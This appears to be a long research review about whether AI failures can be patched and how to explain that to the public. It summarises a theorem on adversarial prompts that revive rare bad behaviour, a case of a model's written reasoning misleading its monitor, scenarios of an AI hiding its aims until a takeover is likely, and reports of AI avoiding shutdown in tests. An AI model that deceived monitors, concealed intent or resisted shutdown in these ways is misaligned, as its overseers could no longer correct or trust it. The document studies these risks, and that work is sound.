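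Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is "grown, not crafted", so engineers can't predict its behavior from a design and have to learn by testing. They divide the history of AI into an earlier period, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and a later one, when it could do both. Researchers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work in the later one "on the first try", according to a passage from the book quoted in Adler's review.

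The book's online supplement, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why tests run before an AI is able to take over may mislead. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of the country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI with no realistic chance of taking over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it has one.

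Researchers might try to solve this by examining the AI's internal workings or by simulating the opportunity convincingly. According to the supplement, either method relies on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody can test in the conditions that matter. The AI may also change a great deal as it becomes more capable, or build successors that work differently inside. Engineers do sometimes succeed the first time in conditions they couldn't reproduce, which is why the book discusses space probes. But they had a solid understanding of what they were building, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers clearly lack.

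The argument doesn't depend on today's corrections failing. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, it could see the failure, still had control, and could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a failure after which none of that would be true, so a long list of successful corrections isn't enough to answer them. But the argument shows only that safety measures would have to carry over from the period when failures can be corrected to the period when they can't, not that they would fail to. One sceptic in the LessWrong discussion observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that we can't tell from such an abstract argument whether AI is a similar case. The book's conclusion also requires that somebody will build an AI capable of taking over, and that it will have aims that lead it to try.

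### What Wolf and colleagues proved

Some people support the strong version of the claim with a mathematical result. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, there is always a prompt that brings it back.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

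P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are its probabilities under the bad and the good source, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types a prompt. Successful training makes α very small. But a prompt shifts the weights. If it contains text that the bad source would be much more likely to produce, the bad source gains weight in whatever the model writes next. Call the average gain per sentence β, on a logarithmic scale. After *n* such sentences the odds in favour of the bad source are roughly

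α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

The exponential term keeps growing with the length of the prompt, so it eventually outweighs any α above zero.

The theorem turns this into a guarantee. Suppose every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

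n = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

For a bad source with a weight α of one in a billion, a β of 5 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. If further training makes the weight a thousand times smaller, it gives a little over six. These values of α and β fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In this theory, then, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer means an attacker needs one or two extra sentences.

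Other defences also lengthen the attack without preventing it. With a protective system prompt, the attack length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals add weight to the good source, so the attacker has to write more. If the developer generates many answers and keeps only the best behaved, the attack needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

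Wolf and colleagues tested the method on Meta's chat-trained version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract a "bad source" from a real model, so they trained a copy to write disagreeable text and prompted the original with passages from its output. The original model's average score turned negative within a few sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed this by only about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before post-training. They conjecture from this that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for an attacker to single out.

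The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The model's weights must stay fixed during use, the two sources must remain distinguishable however long the prompt grows, and the bad source must stay bad after every possible prompt. These conditions don't follow merely from the fact that a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Wolf and colleagues leave open how far real models can be divided into two such sources.

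Even if the assumptions hold, the result applies only to prompts constructed to cause trouble. It doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet the behaviour, or whether a model will misbehave without provocation. It covers the next sentence the model writes, not a long plan. It also doesn't rule out limits on prompt length or other defences outside the model, methods that adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs, or training that eliminates a behaviour completely. It is fair to say that making a behaviour rare doesn't protect a model from someone determined to bring it out, but not that mathematicians have proved AI can't be fixed.

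*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a newer paper with a similar title, is easy to misuse in the same way. It works out the best possible trade-off between improving a model's answers, as rated by a scoring system, and keeping the model close to its original form. It finds that a simple method, which generates several answers and selects the highest-scoring one, comes close to that limit. This result measures how efficient training methods are but does not prove that failures must remain.

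### The case for correcting as you go

Engineers who reject the strong version usually doubt that anyone can perfect a model, but they point out that nobody perfects other large systems either. Many said so in October 2025 in *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI*, a Hacker News discussion of Kane's essay. One commenter objected to Kane's beliefs as descriptions of ordinary software, arguing that sound code can be vulnerable because of its platform or how it was installed, and that fixed bugs do come back. Another had often seen programmers make code worse while trying to repair it.

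On this view, people trust old software because it has survived years of use, not because anyone proved it correct. An engineer who maintains industrial machines described checking for a worn switch or a crushed cable when a 30-year-old machine stops, since the code has worked for decades. Some faults never go away, and people learn to live with them. The engineer imagined a program that crashes whenever somebody types an apostrophe, with a sticky note on the receptionist's monitor to warn new staff.

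AI models might earn trust in this way too. One commenter judged, from impression rather than measurement, that they had become ten times as reliable in two years, and another expected the gains to level off. But the machine's code had stayed the same for decades, while developers may retrain a model every few months, so experience with one version is weaker evidence about the next.

Commenters also disagreed about where the problem matters. One argued that Kane's points are good reasons not to let a model make critical decisions on its own in real time, but that they hardly apply to writing code, where a person should be supervising the work. Several others said that employers don't know what goes on in their employees' heads and rely on them anyway. The reply was that you can teach a person who makes a mistake, whereas a model doesn't learn from a project the way a junior programmer does.

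A commenter who wanted better tests, clear responsibility for failures and slower releases also raised a political objection. If people come to believe that AI is mysterious and nobody can fix it, companies may escape blame for releasing products they knew were unreliable. This risk is a good reason to avoid the strongest wording, even with an audience that would accept it.

A defender of Kane thought the simplifications were true enough for readers who believe that someone can just look at the code and fix the bug, and that a full account of software development would obscure the point. This is reasonable, but "programmers can usually find the faulty lines" is as easy to follow as "programmers can always find them", and it is accurate enough that an engineer in the audience won't object.

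The more constructive part of the case is that protections don't each have to be perfect. Suppose three separate safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

If the same trick fools all three layers, the answer is still one in ten. Real safeguards fall somewhere between. For instance, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor that read it, so that layer added little. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* takes the idea of layers from human institutions, which get dependable work from people by dividing authority, holding them accountable and reviewing what they do, without controlling their thoughts.

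Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They expect extra money to achieve more if companies spend it on control than on alignment. Control here means measures that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, given enough investment and the right policies. But control only helps if companies use it, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

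Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, could strengthen the case further by letting researchers find the cause of a failure and check that it is gone. The field needs further progress before it can do this. One critic in the LessWrong discussion said that a complete human explanation of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, would substantially change their expectations.

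### Protecting society as well as the model

If nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, one response is to prepare the world around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences that includes alignment. They regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. They make this case while expecting AI to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society has to be able to cope with models that no careful developer controls.

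The case for resilience fits the evidence about released copies. A developer can't retrieve weights that strangers have downloaded, but a company those strangers might attack can repair its own software and keep backups. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early version of this case, describing adaptation as a three-step cycle and resilience as society's capacity to carry it out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* presents resilience as an alternative to drastic measures such as restrictions on what companies may release, but also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

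Resilience helps with harms that leave a society able to respond. It is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe a decisive failure that would leave nobody to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that people should identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defend against each. They also reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Kapoor and Narayanan may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but doubts this is the important question, since AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

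### Where the two sides part

Much of this disagreement is about whether early failures resemble later, more dangerous ones. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in the LessWrong discussion that they do. In his view, there will be many generations of Bobs rather than one that goes straight from a mock town to a real country. They will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, with real consequences at each stage. If they tend to pursue hidden aims, Barak expects this to show in failures that grow over time, well before any of them could cause a catastrophe. The tendency would stay invisible only if models that still fail at other tasks hid their intentions perfectly. Many copies would also be running at several companies, and some would probably get caught.

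Barak's critics replied that an AI might have good reason to wait. One imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it passes every test. A careful company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. The company would then have its warning, but it would have run an 18% risk of losing control, and it still wouldn't know how to fix the problem. Another critic, who had worked with Barak on a paper about AI systems that conceal their aims, expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, which would look exactly like progress.

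The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support Barak's kind of view, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The incidents do show that some warnings arrive early, but people would catch clumsy agents on either view, so they reveal little about how visible a more skilful agent would be. Anthropic's training experiments also gave mixed results. Some improvements carried over to new situations and others didn't, and none of the models had a realistic chance of taking over anything.

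The other disagreement is about the pace of progress. Barak assumes that capabilities will grow in steps small enough to learn from. By Barak's reading of a graph from the research organisation METR, the length of task that AI can complete has been roughly quadrupling each year. At that rate, if a company released a new model every three months, each would handle tasks about 40% longer than the last. But retraining can take months, so if progress were much faster, developers would still be correcting one model after a far more capable one had replaced it.

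*The Problem*, an essay that sets out MIRI's position, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. One reader of the essay commented that they would consider a takeover about three times less likely if there were three years to work on AI of roughly human ability before it became clearly superintelligent. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI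 agents produced.

The two sides are closer on the present state of the technology than their conclusions suggest. Barak doesn't expect developers to succeed by default, and believes that current alignment methods won't scale and that researchers need new ones. If developers fail, Barak thinks, they will have had many chances and missed them all. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the last chance is different in kind from the others. A communicator doesn't have to settle that in order to correct the belief that someone can simply patch an AI, and could say:

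Developers can often make a known failure in an AI model much rarer, but they usually can't prove that it will never happen again. So anyone who relies on the model needs other protections. If a failure could do irreversible harm, those protections have to be in place beforehand, because correcting the model afterwards would be too late.

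## What non-specialists believe about how AI works

Whether someone needs to be told that AI failures cannot simply be patched depends on how they think AI works. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for the picture of how something works that a person uses to predict what it will do. (The term is unrelated to AI models.) A mental model can guide behaviour even when it is wrong. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster, although most heating systems run at the same rate until the room reaches the chosen temperature. Similarly, what people expect to happen after a chatbot makes a mistake depends on their mental model of the chatbot.

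### Databases, scripts and predicted words

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults online and weighted the answers to match the national population. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses the full published dataset to examine how well people understand the technology. It reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but most respondents chose a wrong answer when asked what the AI is doing as it responds to a prompt.

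| What people think the AI is doing | Share | How they might expect someone to correct a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Edit the faulty entry |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Not obvious |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Rewrite the line |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% | Tell that person |

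The pollsters did not ask about repair, so the right-hand column is an inference. If it is correct, about two thirds of Americans picture AI in a way that would let somebody fix a wrong answer by finding its source and changing it. This resembles the belief that programmers can patch AI, but it places the fault outside the code. A person who imagines a database may assume that the program works perfectly and that one of its entries is wrong. Telling that person there is no bug in the code won't change their mind, because they already believe the code works.

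Asked how AI systems learn to write, 33% of people thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% chose the most accurate answer, that the AI read huge amounts of text. These figures fit Kane's guess that most people don't know how modern AI differs from ordinary software, though the question didn't mention ordinary software. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules would expect them to fix a failure by finding the bad rule and rewriting it. Even the most accurate answer can suggest too simple a fix, such as removing a misleading book from the text the AI reads.

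Using chatbots seems to teach people little about what goes on inside them. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and is larger for regular users, about 6 points if they were the 30% who used chatbots at least sometimes. Regular users could therefore be slightly better or worse informed than everyone else, but not by a large amount. However, frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about how AI learns, and the youngest adults did best of all the age groups.

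It's easy to see why people choose the database, since a chatbot answers questions within seconds, much as a search engine does. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so people who have seen one list its sources have some grounds for their choice. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three kinds of memory that an AI product may use: the model's weights, the text of the current conversation, and outside storage such as a searchable collection of documents. If the error is in one of those documents, editing it may fix the answer, just as people who believe in the database would expect. But the model still writes the answer, and it can misreport an accurate document.

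### What "predicts words" leaves out

Some of the 28% who chose word prediction may have guessed. The four shares add up to 100%, so the results don't include anyone who said they didn't know. If everyone who was unsure had picked at random, each answer would have received an equal share of the guesses. Only 6% of people chose the hidden person, so guesses could have made up at most 6% of the sample on each answer, or 24% in all. At least 22% of the sample would then have chosen word prediction for a reason. But people rarely guess at random. They rule out answers that sound silly and choose ones that sound familiar, which probably favoured the database.

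People who know that a chatbot predicts words may still expect its makers to correct it easily. Many phones also predict the next word, and some let their owners delete unwanted suggestions. To understand why this approach fails for a chatbot, people also need to know that nobody wrote down the patterns it uses and that the same weights produce its good and bad answers, but the pollsters didn't ask about either fact.

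Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, argues that word prediction is an incomplete description of how AI works. It describes pretraining well, but a finished product may also treat the model's words as commands, carry them out and feed the results back to the model. Each step is still word prediction, but the whole system can search a database or act on the outside world. Lin warns that people who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" may dismiss what such systems can do. These people would have given the best answer in the Searchlight survey, but they might still see no reason to care whether anyone can fix the faults.

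One of the six misconceptions Lin identifies directly concerns repair. People who hold it think post-training only adds a removable safety filter to a neutral core, so they would expect the company to respond to a bad answer by tightening the filter and leaving everything else alone. But post-training changes the model's weights, so Lin advises checking afterwards for lost abilities and shifts in values. Lin doesn't measure how common this misconception is. The list comes from analysing arguments and earlier research, and the publishers' AI policies that Lin uses as case studies contain no explicit example of this one.

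### How people describe AI in their own words

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people supply their own metaphors for AI instead of choosing from a pollster's list. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months and asked them to complete a sentence of the form "AI is like ... because ...". They assured participants that the question was about how they thought of AI and that accuracy didn't matter. After discarding unsuitable responses, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's writing, they had 11,790 metaphors.

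A program sorted the metaphors by similarity of meaning, and the researchers combined its 50 groups into 20. Participants compared AI to a tool, a library, a friend, a brain, a thief and a god. One group, which the researchers named "synthesizer", includes a chef combining ingredients. A chef is closer to how a language model works than a library is, because a chef makes dishes rather than fetching finished ones.

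Each comparison suggests a different response to a fault: replacing a misleading library book, mending or replacing a broken tool, explaining things to a friend, or trying to stop a thief. Participants may not have meant anything so specific, and someone who compares AI to a library may only mean that it contains a lot of information. But the variety of comparisons makes it unlikely that most people picture AI as a program with bugs in it.

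Those pictures also changed over time. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score how human-like and how warm each metaphor made AI seem. The human-likeness score rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely than others to describe AI as human-like. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. If AI has come to seem even more human since then, more people may expect it to learn from a correction as a person would.

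In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots apologise, participants reacted in their own words to several kinds of chatbot error. A minority, 10% by one count, hoped that the AI could learn. Chatbots may encourage this hope when they apologise. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT predicted greater use the following week better than anything else the researchers measured, including success at any kind of task. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when the chatbot acknowledges and corrects a mistake. But the correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the next student can get the same wrong answer, and so can the same student in a new conversation, unless the product has saved a note of the correction.

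### Who sees a chatbot's mistake as an error

Kane expects people to apply what they know about software to AI, which would lead them to see a chatbot's mistake as a software error. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) found that this depended on experience. They had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and interviewed them about its nonsensical replies. Participants who had a background in computer science or already used language models regularly saw the nonsense as an error, while novices thought ChatGPT was acting of its own accord. ChatGPT had seemed polite and soothing, but it suddenly struck participants as alien, or as human-like and possibly hostile to humankind.

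Twenty interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is, and ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model. But the interviews suggest that people who know something about software are the most likely to expect a patch. A complete novice may first need to hear that a strange answer isn't evidence that the model has a hidden will.

Technical training doesn't guarantee an accurate picture either. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students whether they knew why language models hallucinate, or make things up. Of the 52 who answered, nine said they were unsure. Most of the students pointed to the way models generate text, which is broadly right. But many described a kind of research engine that invents something when it can't find the answer in its database. One suspected a bug and wrote that "these codes may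 have some errors". Lin also points out that the same person, even a researcher, can hold informal and technical accounts at the same time.

The students believe that a chatbot looks up its answers and makes one up when the search fails. This version of the database picture is hard to disprove by example, because it can explain a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, which should surprise somebody who believes only that the chatbot looks up answers. The students could also reasonably expect the company to fix the problem by adding the missing entries.

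The students' mental models of AI also affected how they checked answers. About 30% of their comments on verification described going back to the same AI model, for example to ask for its source or how confident it was. A model can invent a source as easily as an answer, though asking for one makes sense to someone who thinks the model can look up where it found something. False or non-existent sources accounted for nearly a quarter of the problems the students reported.

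Some students had seen corrections fail. One described a chatbot that offered a solution, failed, and eventually started the same loop again. Another, who was asked about spotting hallucinations but not about fixing them, wrote that they were "unavoidable until now". The comment doesn't make clear whether the student expected a fix soon.

### The question the surveys leave out

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about repair in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Their University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults, carried out in October 2025, included three statements that each imply a simple fix for made-up answers. Only 9% agreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, 15% that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and 18% that it always tells the truth if the prompt is well written. Between 24%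 and 36% neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement. All three fixes are things a user or product designer could do, so the answers don't show whether people think the developer can correct the model itself.

The survey also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and the rest did neither. The wording is ambiguous. Someone might agree because chatbots wait for a prompt, because they think programmers wrote every response, or because they expect AI always to obey. In the same set of questions, 65% agreed that these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. The two percentages add up to 107, so at least 7% of people must have agreed with both statements. Answers like these may not reflect a settled mental model, since people can answer a survey question without ever having thought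 about how AI works.

The wording also affects how well informed people seem. In the Searchlight survey, 51% knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. The Wisconsin results suggest that many people just don't know the word. Only 40% of people in that survey said they knew what others mean by it, but 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74% that even a definitive answer might be wrong. More than half had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. (Agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing a definition, so the Wisconsin figures may be somewhat generous.)

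People's confidence that they understand AI is a poor guide to how much they know about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of the 5,154 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing if they had to pick one answer or the other each time. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. The university's announcement doesn't list the statements, so it isn't clear whether any concerned how developers make or correct a model.

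None of these surveys asked whether the people who build AI understand how it arrives at its answers, or whether they could find a fault and remove it for good. The closest item is in a questionnaire for children in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), which includes the statement "There is no way to control hallucinations in chatbot development." A child who thinks nothing helps would agree, but the item can't distinguish a child who thinks a programmer can remove the problem completely from a well-informed one, because both would disagree. The number of people who believe that AI can be patched therefore remains unknown. The two thirds in the Searchlight survey have a picture of AI that would make the belief reasonable, but some of them may never have considered the matter.

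### Concern and support for regulation

People can worry about AI without understanding how models work. In the Rutgers survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and 59% said governments should regulate it strictly because of its potential risks, compared with 25% who preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Nearly two thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

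People who understand AI better do not clearly worry more about it. In the Searchlight survey, college graduates knew more than others about how AI learns. But in the Wisconsin survey, 48% of both college graduates and people with no education beyond high school thought AI would be very risky for society. This comparison is rough because it uses education as a stand-in for understanding and combines two different samples. A proper test would measure knowledge and concern in the same people.

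People's support for regulation isn't evidence of what they think about repair either. They may support it because they fear for their jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Or they may distrust the companies, as 59% did in the Pew survey. Someone who thinks companies could fix the faults in their AI but don't bother has a good reason to want strict rules. If that person learned that developers often can't guarantee a correction, they might still want strict rules, but different ones, such as limits on where companies may use a model instead of fines for leaving known faults in place.

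### Confidence that humans will stay in control

The reader of Kane's *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* who blamed a conviction that humans will always be in control described it as an intuition that nothing can be smarter than humans, or that nothing can influence the world more than we do. The reader added that even if engineers could design a superintelligent AI the way they design other software, most people wouldn't expect it to drastically change politics or the world order.

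Some people may be confident that humans will stay in control of AI because they think engineers can fix whatever goes wrong. Explaining to them why AI failures cannot simply be patched might weaken both beliefs.

Polling offers only indirect evidence on which belief is more common. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what Americans think AI can do. Many knew that it can translate and recommend films. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. This fits the reader's explanation to some extent, because people who don't know that AI models have tried to avoid shutdown in tests have less reason to question human control. But people can be unaware of what current models can do without being sure that no AI could ever escape control.

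Other answers suggest that many people are far from confident. In the Wisconsin survey, 59% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 70% that it will have harmful unintended outcomes. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Respondents might not insist on human control if they thought it was guaranteed. In the study by Rapp and colleagues, some nonsensical output from ChatGPT was enough to make it seem potentially hostile to humankind.

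These results don't refute the reader's view, which was about AI more intelligent than any person. Somebody can refuse to let a program decide on parole and still find it absurd that a machine might one day take over. A person who says "they'll sort it out" may be thinking of engineers who find the faulty line of code, or may just feel that people always come out on top. An explanation of how developers train models addresses only the first of these beliefs.

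## Explaining the difference: comparisons, definitions and demonstrations

### Deciding what to explain

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, propose that communicators concentrate on what people need to know and don't already know. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell people, then pass the draft around to colleagues who may know very little about the audience. If the explanation confuses or bores readers, the communicators may well blame the readers.

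The method built on this rule, called the mental models approach, came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff divide it into five steps. Communicators first ask members of the audience what they are trying to decide, and ask scientists what they know that bears on the decision. Second, they draw the relevant science as an influence diagram, in which each factor is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. In a diagram about Covid, for example, an arrow would run from age to the risk of severe illness. Third, they interview people from the audience with open questions, so that they describe the subject in their own words. The communicators then compare these interviews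 with the diagram, and finally write something that fills the gaps. They test each draft by asking readers to say whatever comes to mind as they read, then revise and test again.

Both experts and their audiences can have gaps in what they know. In Kenya, experts who wanted farmers to disinfect poultry carcasses with a chemical dip did not know that customers avoided the treated meat because they feared the chemicals. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, people assumed that the contamination would last, as it does at toxic waste sites, when it is easy to deal with. People who believe AI failures can simply be patched make the opposite mistake and think that repair is easier than it is.

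The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches from 2014, found over 100 articles that applied the method but only 12 studies that tested the resulting material against a control. All 12 reported a benefit on at least some measures, most often knowledge. But only five reported assigning people at random, and only four tested the material on the people it was meant for. Each of the seven American studies had at least one of the method's inventors as an author.

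### Applying the method to the belief in patches

*Risk Communication* (2001), in which Morgan and colleagues set out the method, advises letting the audience's decision guide the experts' diagram. Suppose a manager must decide whether a chatbot may answer customers and issue refunds without supervision. The outcome to predict is harm to the customers or the company. Arrows lead to that outcome from three factors: how often the model gives wrong answers, whether a person checks them, and what the ordinary code around the model lets it do. Another arrow runs from the supplier's corrections to the rate of wrong answers.

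A manager who believes in patches expects each correction to eliminate a known fault, so human checks look like a temporary expense. An expert expects the fault to become rarer by an amount that nobody can be sure of, so the checks remain worth paying for. Understanding this difference could change the manager's decision about whether to keep the checks. Learning how a training program calculates its error or how many weights the model has would not, so an explanation for this manager can leave both out. Other audiences need other facts. A legislator considering rules for published weights, for instance, needs to know that nobody can recall the copies.

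The audience's side of the comparison requires interviews about how people think developers correct a model. The closest available are in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021), which reports two-hour interviews with 25 Americans about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. The interviewees recognized that AI makes mistakes, even fatal ones, but they were overwhelmingly convinced that any harm came from "glitches and inaccuracies", which they treated as exceptions in a technology they considered more accurate and less biased than people. They also assumed that AI inevitably improves with time. Someone who holds both views would probably expect the glitches to disappear, but the researchers do not report asking about repair, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed.

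The same people talked about data that somebody "fed" into AI and answers that it "spits out", with little idea of what happened in between. They concluded that accurate data would produce trustworthy results. If a communicator tells them only that the fault is in the data and not in the code, they may expect someone to correct the data.

Conklin and colleagues also advise against opening with the false belief, because people tend to remember what they hear first. They had not yet tested this initial advice on AI messages. If they are right, an explanation should start with how a model comes to behave as it does, rather than with "you may think that engineers can just patch it".

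### What the FrameWorks Institute tested

Conklin and colleagues worked for the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. The institute later tested what it calls frames, ways of presenting a subject that make some features and conclusions more prominent than others. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers research with 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024. The researchers wanted people to understand bias in AI and support policies against it, so their results are only indirectly relevant to explaining why AI failures cannot simply be patched.

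In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, such as whether it can reason like a human and whether its results are always accurate. Each person then read one of five definitions of AI, all about finding patterns in large amounts of data, and rated the statements again. Of the two definitions that did best, one called AI "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and the other added that AI has no awareness or consciousness like a human's. Understanding improved across the group, though only 21% of people said theirs had changed. Because everyone read a definition, the pilot can't separate the effect of reading it from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

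Neither definition would do much to correct the belief that AI failures can simply be patched. A hand-written program that flags unusual bank payments also looks for patterns in data, and a programmer can patch it. Both definitions leave out that training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

The researchers also wrote seven metaphors and tried them in short interviews. They compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game and a router saw. An amplifier boosts sound but can also distort it, much as AI can boost the biases in its data. Only the saw metaphor was about correction. A carpenter who sets up the saw badly cuts a groove that runs increasingly off course, and AI likewise "must be corrected early and often". This conveys that early errors are hard to undo, but a carpenter can see the groove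 and knows which setting to change. The researchers did not include the saw in their surveys.

The main evidence comes from three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. Each participant either saw one of 32 short messages for at least 30 seconds or, in the control group, went straight to the questions. Compared with the control group, people who read that AI amplifies society's biases agreed about 4% less that AI is unbiased and 3.6% more that biased AI causes harm, though the second difference was too uncertain to meet the researchers' usual standard. The metaphor that AI echoes society's biases made little difference by itself, but a version about echoing the interests of powerful people made participants agree 6.5% more that biased generative AI causes harm. Explaining that AI is only as good as its training data also reduced agreement that AI is unbiased. The institute's advice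 did not include a message that compared AI to taping shredded documents back together.

These effects are small, and the researchers measured them immediately after people read the message. The control group read nothing, so the experiments can't show that a metaphor works better than a plain explanation of the same length. With 32 messages and several measures for each, a few differences would probably look significant by chance.

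The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, recommends presenting bias as systemic, "not a glitch", and never as accidental or rare. The reasoning applies to other failures too. People who see a fault as an exception will expect someone to remove it. If they learn that it comes from the way developers make the model, they have a reason to ask what the developers would have to change. But the institute's messages trace bias mainly to the data, so people could come to think that cleaning the data is all it takes. That is a sensible remedy for a small system that scores patients or loan applicants, but a much less dependable one for a language model.

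Some of the recommended wording might strengthen the belief that AI failures can be patched. To show that AI depends on people, one message describes the team that chooses the data, programs and adjusts the AI, and makes sure "it is working as designed". Two versions of this message reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%. But a reader could reasonably conclude that the team checks the AI against a design and corrects any differences. A communicator could still describe the team, but say that it chooses the training data, decides what to reward, and tests the result.

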